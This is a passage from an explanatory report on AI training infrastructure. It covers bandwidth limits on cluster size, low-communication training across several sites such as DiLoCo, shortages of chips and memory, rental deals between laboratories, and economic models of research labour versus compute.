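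### Which improvement raises the ceiling most

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's first ceiling, 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month dense run on H100 servers, depends on the smallest block of work that keeps a server busy. The sides of that block grow with arithmetic speed divided by network bandwidth. The number of tokens it needs grows with arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth. Putting both into the formula for the ceiling gives:

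largest efficient run ∝ (network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² ÷ (arithmetic speed)⁴

| Change | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|
| Double the network bandwidth | 16 times as high |
| Double the memory bandwidth | 4 times as high |
| Double the arithmetic speed | One sixteenth as high |
| Double all three | 4 times as high |

Doubling the speed of arithmetic lowers the ceiling because it doubles the smallest efficient block in all three dimensions, so only an eighth as many servers can share the work. Each server is twice as fast, so together they do a quarter as much. The formula squares that quarter to a sixteenth, because the model must also be smaller to finish in three months, which leaves less work to divide among the servers.

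Faster chips are still useful despite this ceiling, which applies to runs that have to finish in a fixed time without losing efficiency. Current runs are well below it. If arithmetic speed doubled and nothing else changed, the ceiling would fall to 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would still fit under it and would need only half as many chips to finish in the same time. Above the ceiling, the faster cluster would still do at least as much work as the old one, but at lower utilisation.

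H100 servers have 3.2 times the arithmetic speed of A100 servers, but only twice the network bandwidth and 2.2 times the memory bandwidth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that this imbalance lowered the ceiling on the size of training runs from 3 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

Larger domains raise the ceiling. The calculation treats a whole server as one chip. A 72-chip domain built from the same chips, with the same scale-out bandwidth per chip, has nine times as much of all three quantities as an eight-chip server. Because the exponents add up to two, the ceiling would be 81 times as high, or about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. This assumes that traffic inside the domain never causes a delay, which is optimistic for tensor and expert parallelism.

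The exponents apply while the chips keep the model's parameters in HBM. If a cluster is large and well connected enough to hold them in on-chip memory, the formula no longer depends on memory bandwidth, and doubling the arithmetic speed cuts the ceiling only to a quarter.

Once latency is the limit, more bandwidth no longer helps. The ceiling on training compute then varies with the inverse square of latency, so cutting latency from 9 microseconds to 0.9 would raise the ceiling a hundredfold, from 3 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^32 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is about the most that technology like today's could achieve.

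They also tested improvements in their fuller simulation, which includes several limits at once:

| Hypothetical H100 cluster | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| A tenth of the latency | 1 × 10^29 FLOP | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP | 7 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 FLOP | 1 × 10^32 FLOP |

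For dense models, lower latency alone raises the ceiling on run size 5-fold, and faster links alone raise it 20-fold. Together they raise it 2,500-fold, because removing only one limit soon exposes the other. A laboratory that wants to repeat a run the size of Grok 4's doesn't need either improvement and would benefit more from lower hardware rental costs.

### What DeepSeek asked for and what Meta changed

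DeepSeek's main request is for chip makers to combine the scale-up and scale-out networks. A single network adapter would connect to both and forward traffic between them. A separate communication processor would copy tokens to several experts and add up the results. The GPU does this work now, so the change could make up to 15 per cent of an H800's processors available for the model's arithmetic.

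Zhao and colleagues also want network hardware to compress data. They designed an 8-bit format that spaces its values logarithmically, and in tests on models with about 7 billion parameters it was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats. But encoding and decoding it on the GPU could add 50 to 100 per cent overhead to the data exchange, so DeepSeek didn't use it.

DeepSeek also asks for co-packaged optics. Optical cables need a device at each end to convert between electrical signals and light. This device is usually a plug-in module at the edge of the switch, so electrical signals have to cross a circuit board to reach it, which takes power. Co-packaged optics puts the device right beside the switch chip. DeepSeek expects this to allow more bandwidth and use less energy. Nvidia announced its first switches of this kind in March 2025. Optical links could also extend a scale-up domain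 over many racks, but light would still take about 5 nanoseconds to travel each metre of fibre.

Chip makers have already met some of DeepSeek's requests. Blackwell chips apply the scaling factors of small number formats in hardware, and Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network adapter can spread traffic over four separate networks, or planes. DeepSeek had built eight planes for V3, one for each GPU in a server. Each plane needs only two layers of switches, and the design can connect up to 16,384 GPUs. DeepSeek estimates that this design costs $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network. DeepSeek also trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs with a conventional single-plane network. A training step took 19.95 seconds on that network and 19.93 seconds on the eight-plane one, so the cheaper design did not slow training at that size.

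Meta improved both its network and its software. In the Llama 3 network, the GPUs in one zone could together send seven times as much data as the links to other zones could carry. Meta cut this ratio to 2.8 for the new cluster.

Nvidia's standard communication library copies data through a temporary buffer in small pieces and repeatedly waits for messages from the receiver. These waits add up over the long links between buildings. Meta's library sends the data directly and adjusts the amount in transit to suit the length of the route. A link that carries 50 gigabytes per second with a delay of 4 microseconds needs 200 kilobytes in transit to stay full. With 30 times the delay, it needs 6 megabytes. Sending much more than that overfills the switches.

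Llama 4's training steps took up to 12 per cent less time with the new library, and startup for a job on 96,000 GPUs was up to 11 times faster. A 12 per cent saving on a run of 10^26 FLOP would be worth about $13 million to $25 million at the rental prices used earlier.

### Training across several sites

A laboratory may not have enough power or space for all its chips in one place. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft has said that training across data centres or even regions might sometimes be the only feasible option, according to the online notes *multicluster training*. Google already trains this way, according to the same notes. Each TPU superpod holds a replica of the model, and the replicas pool their gradients across superpods and data centres.

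Pooling gradients at every step takes a lot of bandwidth. If two sites train a trillion-parameter model together and exchange 16-bit gradients, each site has to receive 2 terabytes per step. With 20-second steps, that requires at least 800 gigabits per second in each direction. If the sites exchanged updates once every hundred steps, 8 gigabits per second would be enough on average.

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a Google method for training with such rare exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model normally for a fixed number of steps, often 30 or more, then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange. The sites average these movements and treat the average as a gradient to update a shared model, using momentum to carry over part of the previous updates. Every site then continues training from the updated model.

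Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how much bandwidth between sites would keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time while training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Ordinary data parallelism needed 687 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needed 72 when the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps and 28 when they did so every 300.

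They also measured how the method affects model quality. The table shows how DiLoCo, with an exchange every 30 steps, changed the loss relative to ordinary data-parallel training on the same number of tokens.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
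| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

DiLoCo's loss penalty shrinks as models grow and rises with the number of replicas. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with two replicas reached a lower loss than ordinary training. But a single replica, which saves no communication between sites, did just as well, so the momentum step probably explains the gain. Splitting the training among four replicas raised the loss by about 0.5 per cent compared with that single replica. If loss converts to data at roughly the rate in Nvidia's 4-bit tests, a laboratory would need around 16 per cent more data to make up for it.

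Spreading a run over many sites remains difficult. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), all the low-communication methods tested at 178 million parameters got worse as the number of workers increased, although a new way of combining the workers' updates reduced the loss. In *SPICE* (2026), workers exchange small parts of their models directly with one another. When bandwidth was tight, sending fewer numbers to more peers worked better than sending more to fewer peers.

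### Training without waiting for every site

In the original DiLoCo, all sites have to wait for the slowest one at each exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at every step. After a short grace period for late updates, a central program combines those that have arrived, giving more weight to updates from groups of chips that have processed more text.

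They trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens while simulating the failures of 1.2 million chips. With ordinary training that could drop faulty chips, the cluster did useful work 58 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the new method with eight groups. Average scores on text tests were almost the same, at 69.7 and 69.8. The method also matched ordinary training on dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and on small mixture-of-experts models.

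The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, almost six times the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would have about as many failures as 210,000 did in the simulation. Ordinary training spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work with 150,000 simulated chips and 80 per cent with 300,000, so at Meta's rate the new method would gain much less than it did in the simulation.

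The grace period matters when chips run at different speeds. In a test on two generations of TPU, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the system updated the model as soon as any one group sent its results. Adding the grace period raised the score to 37.0. A laboratory could use a grace period to add older or temporarily idle chips to a run.

An exact repeat would have to reproduce the order of events, as in asynchronous reinforcement learning. The system can record and replay that order, which also helps engineers trace a fault. A repeat meant to measure the effect of chance would need new timings as well as a new seed.

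Google DeepMind (2026) has also used the method outside simulations, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The training ran over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second and was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. By comparison, a single H100's connection to the scale-out network carries 400 gigabits per second.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run over the ordinary internet. About 17 participants at a time, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. After every 30 steps, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 parameters. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits. Sending every change in 32 bits would have taken 131,072 bits per block. The software kept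 the unsent changes and added them to the next round. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes the compression method in more detail.

Each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips computed for 94.5 per cent of the time. The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above Llama 2 70B (65.6) and LLM360 K2 (65.5), both trained in ordinary data centres. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6, below Llama 2 70B (84.3) and K2 (82.9). These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the network, because the three models also differ in their data and training methods.

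By the six-FLOP rule, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. Even if the method works at frontier scale, a laboratory could not use it to repeat a conventional run faithfully. Scattered or idle chips could do the arithmetic, but exchanging data so rarely would change the training method, and a difference between the two models might come from that change instead of chance.

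## How chip supply decides when large experiments happen

A laboratory that wants its chips in one cluster has to order them long before it knows which experiments it will run on them. Tom's Hardware found in Anthropic's S-1 that the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in December 2026 its researchers are working mostly on chips it ordered in the second half of 2025.

Companies that order chips that early have to guess how many they will need. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its compute bill had not quite quadrupled. Amodei had warned in December 2025 of a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) explains that the company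 turns customers away if chips arrive late and pays for idle computers if customers do. So far Anthropic has had too few chips.

### From a silicon wafer to a working cluster

In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all moved their main AI chips to the same 3-nanometre manufacturing process at Taiwan's TSMC. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a forecast by SemiAnalysis that these lines would run at over 100 per cent of capacity in the second half of the year, and that TSMC would need at least two years to catch up with demand. AI chips took just under 60 per cent of the lines' output in 2026 and could take 86 per cent in 2027.

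Much of the rest goes into smartphones. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. At 8-bit precision, those GPUs would match the computing power of about 6 million H100s. All the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 matched about 20 million H100s.

Offering more money doesn't quickly produce more wafers. Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that TSMC turned down requests from both Nvidia and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. TSMC's new 3-nanometre lines in Arizona won't start until 2027. Buyers can't easily switch to another manufacturer. The research firm TrendForce, quoted in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*, says that Samsung and Intel lag behind TSMC at 3 nanometres and that most of today's chip designs were settled one to three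 years ago. Nvidia anticipated the shortage and reserved wafers, packaging and memory early. Google and others didn't secure some key parts in time, which limited their output.

The next step is packaging, in which TSMC mounts the processor and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base. Packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. A Blackwell chip also takes three to four times as long to test as an H100-generation chip, and a Rubin chip may take seven times as long. But TSMC aims to increase packaging from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027, and TrendForce expected the packaging shortage to ease slightly that year.

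The outlook for memory is worse. Analysts expect supply of high-bandwidth memory to meet only about 60 per cent of demand by the end of 2027 (cited in Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*). Most new factories won't open before 2027 or 2028. The chief executive of SK Hynix, which makes more than half of this memory, expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October the company still expected the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). That date deserves some caution, because a memory maker profits when customers expect a long shortage, and SK Hynix had just reported record quarterly revenue.

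Finished chips need a building and electricity. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt site can take two years or less to build. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Skilled workers are also scarce. A contractor building for Anthropic in upstate New York had to compete with the owners of a football stadium for electricians, and eventually asked the union for travelling workers at extra cost.

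Installation adds a few weeks to three months. Racks arrive in batches. According to Epoch AI, lenders are paying for one large set of Anthropic's TPUs in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the systems arrive. The first batches are enough for small experiments, but a run that needs the whole cluster can't start until the last one arrives. Engineers then have to find the faulty parts, which are most common in new hardware.

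The table combines these figures with estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2025. Many of the steps overlap, so you can't add their times to get a total.

| Step | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |
| Upgrade an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| Receive new packaging equipment | Up to 8 months |
| Build a very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
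| Buy tens of thousands of accelerators | About 6 months |
| Install delivered accelerators | A few weeks to 3 months |

Chip manufacturing is probably the industry's tightest constraint in late 2026, with 3-nanometre wafers and memory both short. If most buyers lacked power more than chips, they would have less reason to ask TSMC for more than it can make. In September, Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, instead blamed a "huge shortage of the power and labor", but the two views can both be true. Anthropic now buys chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so its next difficulty is finding sites with power to run them. It first lowered its minimum site size to 200 megawatts and has since become open to 50-megawatt sites supplemented with batteries and natural gas.

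### New clusters and the runs that followed

When a large cluster opens, a laboratory can do runs that would have taken far too long before. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The last column assumes that the whole site is used for one run, in 16-bit arithmetic and at 40 per cent utilisation.

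| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Days for a run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 | 293 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 146 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 | 98 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 62 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 38 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1.1 million | 27 |

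The trend rests on only ten past records, and when Epoch AI allowed for errors in the sizes and dates, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Separate data on power support the central estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. If chips also do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year, as Rahman found, capacity should grow about 3.2-fold a year.

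Grok 3 is the clearest example of a training run that had to wait for a cluster. xAI tried to arrange capacity with Oracle, then decided it would be faster to build its own. It built Colossus 1 in 122 days, had about 100,000 H100s there by September 2024, and released Grok 3 in February 2025. OpenAI had trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on a Microsoft cluster of 25,000 A100s, and Meta trained the Llama 3 models of 2024 on its own clusters of roughly 20,000 GPUs. The clusters used for these flagship models therefore grew fourfold in number of chips in about two years, and more than fourfold in speed.

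A bigger site doesn't always lead to a bigger run. By mid-2026, the largest site had nearly four times the capacity that Colossus 1 had in early 2025, but Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest run Epoch AI had recorded. Some larger runs may be secret. But laboratories also share sites, as three companies do with Colossus 2, and use them for serving customers, reinforcement learning and many smaller experiments.

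Site capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year and the length of runs 1.4-fold. Together these make about 4.6-fold growth, which is most of the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute. Runs will soon be as long as is worthwhile, and larger clusters will then have to supply nearly all the growth. But Epoch AI expects cluster growth to pause soon, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a jump to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents around the end of that year.

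During the pause, a laboratory that wants a much larger run will have to train for longer, use smaller number formats or link several sites. Repeating a run of the current size should get easier, because other sites are nearing the record for computing capacity. Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and a Google-linked site in Iowa would each reach about a million H100-equivalents by November 2026.

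### Who gets the chips inside a laboratory

AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, train their next flagship model and try out ideas, and demand from customers is growing fastest. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's chips can generate about 3.4 times as many tokens each year for a given model, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. The demand figures rely on rough proxies, such as the token counts Google reports, which cover models of unknown size. Even so, if demand roughly tripled relative to supply every year, research would come under heavy pressure.

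At Anthropic, the shortage has affected customers instead. Serving them took at most 44 per cent of its compute in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 per cent a year later. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers faced usage limits and outages in spring 2026. Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while use of its coding assistant Codex was surging.

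Researchers also compete with one another for chips. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal described this competition at Google, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, whose keynote on the compute needs of larger models was mentioned earlier. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. Even one of the field's most valued researchers couldn't count on getting chips, though the Journal doesn't establish that he left because of the cut.

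Google has a formal process for allocating compute, but its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it to support projects he considers important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, has expressed frustration that long-term research gets too little compute. Repeating an old run is even harder to justify, because it has neither a product nor a new idea behind it.

### Renting from a rival

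The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent in the year to October 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures in the Journal's report. If the rental prices used in earlier examples rose by the same percentage, the cost of a 10^26-FLOP run would rise from $105–210 million to $168–336 million.

Renting has also become slower. In September 2025 Epoch AI put the lead time for renting a few hundred or thousand GPUs at roughly zero. Cloud companies now often want contracts of several years and as much as 30 per cent of the payment upfront. One start-up in the Y Combinator programme couldn't find a suitable contract for 120 GPUs for two months. If those were H100s, they would have done about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, or a four-hundredth of a 10^26-FLOP run. Some companies add to the shortage by reserving more GPUs than they need because they fear running short.

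Anthropic's search for chips led it to a competitor. In late March 2026 Brown visited Elon Musk at xAI's offices in California, and in May Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The deal covered all of Colossus 1, the site xAI had built to train Grok 3, and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year. If that covered only the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, each would cost $5.70 an hour. The true rate is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

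Colossus 1 could do a 10^26-FLOP run in about ten days. Anthropic rented it mainly because the success of its coding tool, Claude Code, had left the company short of chips to serve customers.

The agreement has since grown. Anthropic's S-1 lists it at up to $120.5 billion into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, expected in December 2026. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The chips are therefore risky for the longest training runs, because SpaceX could take them back long before an eight-month run finished.

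Meta considered giving Anthropic chips but decided against it for now. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor, which makes it harder for Anthropic to get enough capacity from them, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026).

### Laboratories with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. At the earlier rental prices, one 10^26-FLOP run would have cost between half and nearly all of the $216 million that Z.ai disclosed for a year of research compute. For MiniMax, it would have cost between three quarters and one and a half times the year's research compute budget. These companies can study small models and run tests at moderate scale, but a single experiment at 10^26 FLOP would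 leave them little money for anything else.

US export controls keep the best chips out of China, and Chinese factories can't yet replace them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Using the whole site, Alibaba could do a 10^26-FLOP run in about three weeks, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take nearly four months. So China has enough hardware for some very large runs, but its developers don't have enough to keep up their other experiments and services at the same time.

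Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. Tang Jie of Z.ai said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the compute gap had not changed much yet, but expected new American data centres to widen it.

A laboratory with less compute can save some by copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Training on a stronger model's answers may cut the compute needed for similar abilities several-fold, but Epoch AI doubts this is enough to close a tenfold gap. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a laboratory that learned a rival's whole recipe on release day would need perhaps three months to train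 a model with it.

Academic groups are further back in the queue for chips, but they can repeat their experiments. A group with eight H100s could do all fifty of the PolyPythias runs, which tested the effect of the random seed, in about six weeks. That hardware would not be enough to do the same test on frontier models.

Smaller companies don't always get the chips they were promised. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the Journal that "lots of things have been announced and then canceled", and that others turned out much smaller than planned. Arcee, which builds open models, had secured money and computing capacity from a partner, but the deal fell through when the data centre ran late.

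### How long compute can keep growing this fast

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute would soon grow more slowly because each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. A laboratory can rent a few hundred GPUs, but it needs a new data centre for hundreds of thousands, and may need new chip factories for around $300 billion of chips. Investors also want to see what one model earns before they pay for a cluster ten times the size, so longer lead times delay the next investment too. OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

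The argument assumes that investors will wait and that builders cannot speed up. But xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, instead of the usual one to two years, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI concedes that a tenfold increase might add as little as four months.

So far spending has sped up. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold rate used in the forecast. The two companies have done this partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

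At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation. If they start from 20 per cent and keep quadrupling while the world triples, their share after t years is:

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80 per cent in five. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the largest two or three developers would each have 15 to 20 per cent by the end of 2027. OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent at the end of 2025, and at these growth rates it would have 18 to 27 per cent by the end of 2027.

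Once the largest laboratories use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as factories make more. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling after that point, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Epoch AI also reports that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

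Anthropic's plans suggest that its computing power will grow more slowly. OpenAI estimates that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic expected more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. If its chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, its computing power would grow about 3.5-fold in 2026 and 2.8-fold in 2027.

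When growth in total compute slows, the largest training runs may not slow immediately. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that laboratories could keep these runs growing fivefold for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of the chips. Laboratories would have to take those chips from customers or smaller experiments.

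## Whether compute or research labour limits progress more

A laboratory that is short of chips can partly compensate with research labour. Good researchers drop weak ideas before testing them and design small experiments that answer more questions. AI models now do some of this work, and a laboratory can add that kind of labour much faster than it can hire people or build data centres. The added labour could speed up progress a great deal on existing chips if labour is the tighter limit, but if compute is, the extra researchers, human or AI, will mostly be waiting to run their experiments.

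### A formula with two inputs

Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Here the inputs are research labour and research compute. The output is the speed of software progress, meaning how fast better algorithms, data and training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests roughly this form:

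speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Doubling the labour makes progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. Doubling the compute makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. To double the speed by increasing only one of them, a laboratory would need 3.5 times as much labour or 4.7 times as much compute. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that if compute triples every year, the combined research input grows about 1.6-fold a year even with constant labour.

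In this formula, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. A more general one, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), drops that assumption:

speed = [a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a measures how much labour matters, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that always buys the cheapest mix will use about σ per cent more compute per unit of labour. When σ equals 1, the formula reduces to Greenblatt's, with a = 0.55. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

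Below 1, even unlimited labour has a limited effect. Measure labour and compute so that both start at 1, then let labour grow while compute stays fixed. Because ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves:

greatest possible speed-up = (1 − a)^(1/ρ)

If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the limit with a = 0.55 is 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up from ten times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
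|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 24 |
| 1 | 3.5 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.8 | No limit |

An elasticity of 0.8 is hard to tell from 1 when labour grows tenfold, but the difference matters greatly if labour grows a millionfold. Data from ordinary growth in staff may therefore be a poor guide to a laboratory with vast numbers of AI researchers.

### Two answers from the same four companies

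In 2025 Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ from what laboratories buy. As compute gets cheaper, a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions won't. For a company that picks the cheapest mix:

log(compute ÷ labour) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

σ is the slope of a line through the data. Whitfill and Wu collected figures for DeepMind (2014 to 2024), OpenAI (2016 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 to 2024). They gave each company its own constant so that lasting differences between companies would not distort the slope. They found a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour easy substitutes. At that value, halving the price of compute leads a laboratory to use about six times as much of it per employee.

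They then changed one assumption. Perhaps researchers don't need a certain amount of arithmetic so much as a certain number of near-frontier experiments, test runs at a substantial fraction of the compute of the largest run. The number a laboratory can afford is its research compute divided by the size of each experiment, and each one costs more as frontier runs grow. Putting that into the equation gives:

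log(compute ÷ labour) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × log(size of frontier run)

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but zero is well within the margin of error, and a value of zero would mean that a laboratory needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions.

The answer reverses when compute is measured in near-frontier experiments instead of FLOP, because their prices moved in opposite directions. FLOP got cheaper while wages stayed roughly level, and laboratories bought far more FLOP per employee, as they would if chips could substitute for people. Near-frontier experiments got more expensive because frontier runs grew faster than chips improved. If people could have substituted for those experiments, laboratories should have shifted their spending towards people, but they spent a growing share on compute.

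Both results held up when Whitfill and Wu used only recent years, left out 2024 or looked at DeepMind alone. They prefer the second version because adding the size of frontier runs should not have changed σ if the first had been right. Allowing for guesswork in the data, the 95 per cent range for σ is about 1.2 to 3.9 in the first version and −0.7 to 0.5 in the second. Even if σ were 0.5, unlimited labour would make progress only slightly more than twice as fast.

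The data support that conclusion only weakly, though, and Whitfill and Wu changed their own minds only a little. They couldn't observe research compute, so they estimated each company's training compute and multiplied it by one fixed ratio, taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio was wrong by the same factor everywhere, the constant would absorb the error. But the results would be distorted if the true ratio changed over the years, especially in the second version, where using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax suggest that the ratio also differs more than twofold between companies.

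Laboratories also don't buy the two inputs as freely as the theory requires. Researchers get much of their pay in shares, and chips often come through partnerships with cloud companies. A company can train and manage only so many new people at once. If it can't hire fast enough, it will end up with more chips per employee whatever σ is.

### Do experiments have to grow with the frontier?

People who doubt that near-frontier experiments limit progress can point to past trends. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the world's AI compute grows threefold a year, as it did in 2025, the number of frontier-sized runs it can support falls by 40 per cent a year, to 8 per cent of the original number after five years. If progress depended on that number, it should have slowed badly, but Epoch AI still estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given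 result by two-thirds each year.

One answer is that the leading laboratories took a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If the compute used by its largest runs grew fivefold each year, the number of such runs it could do fell by only a fifth each year.

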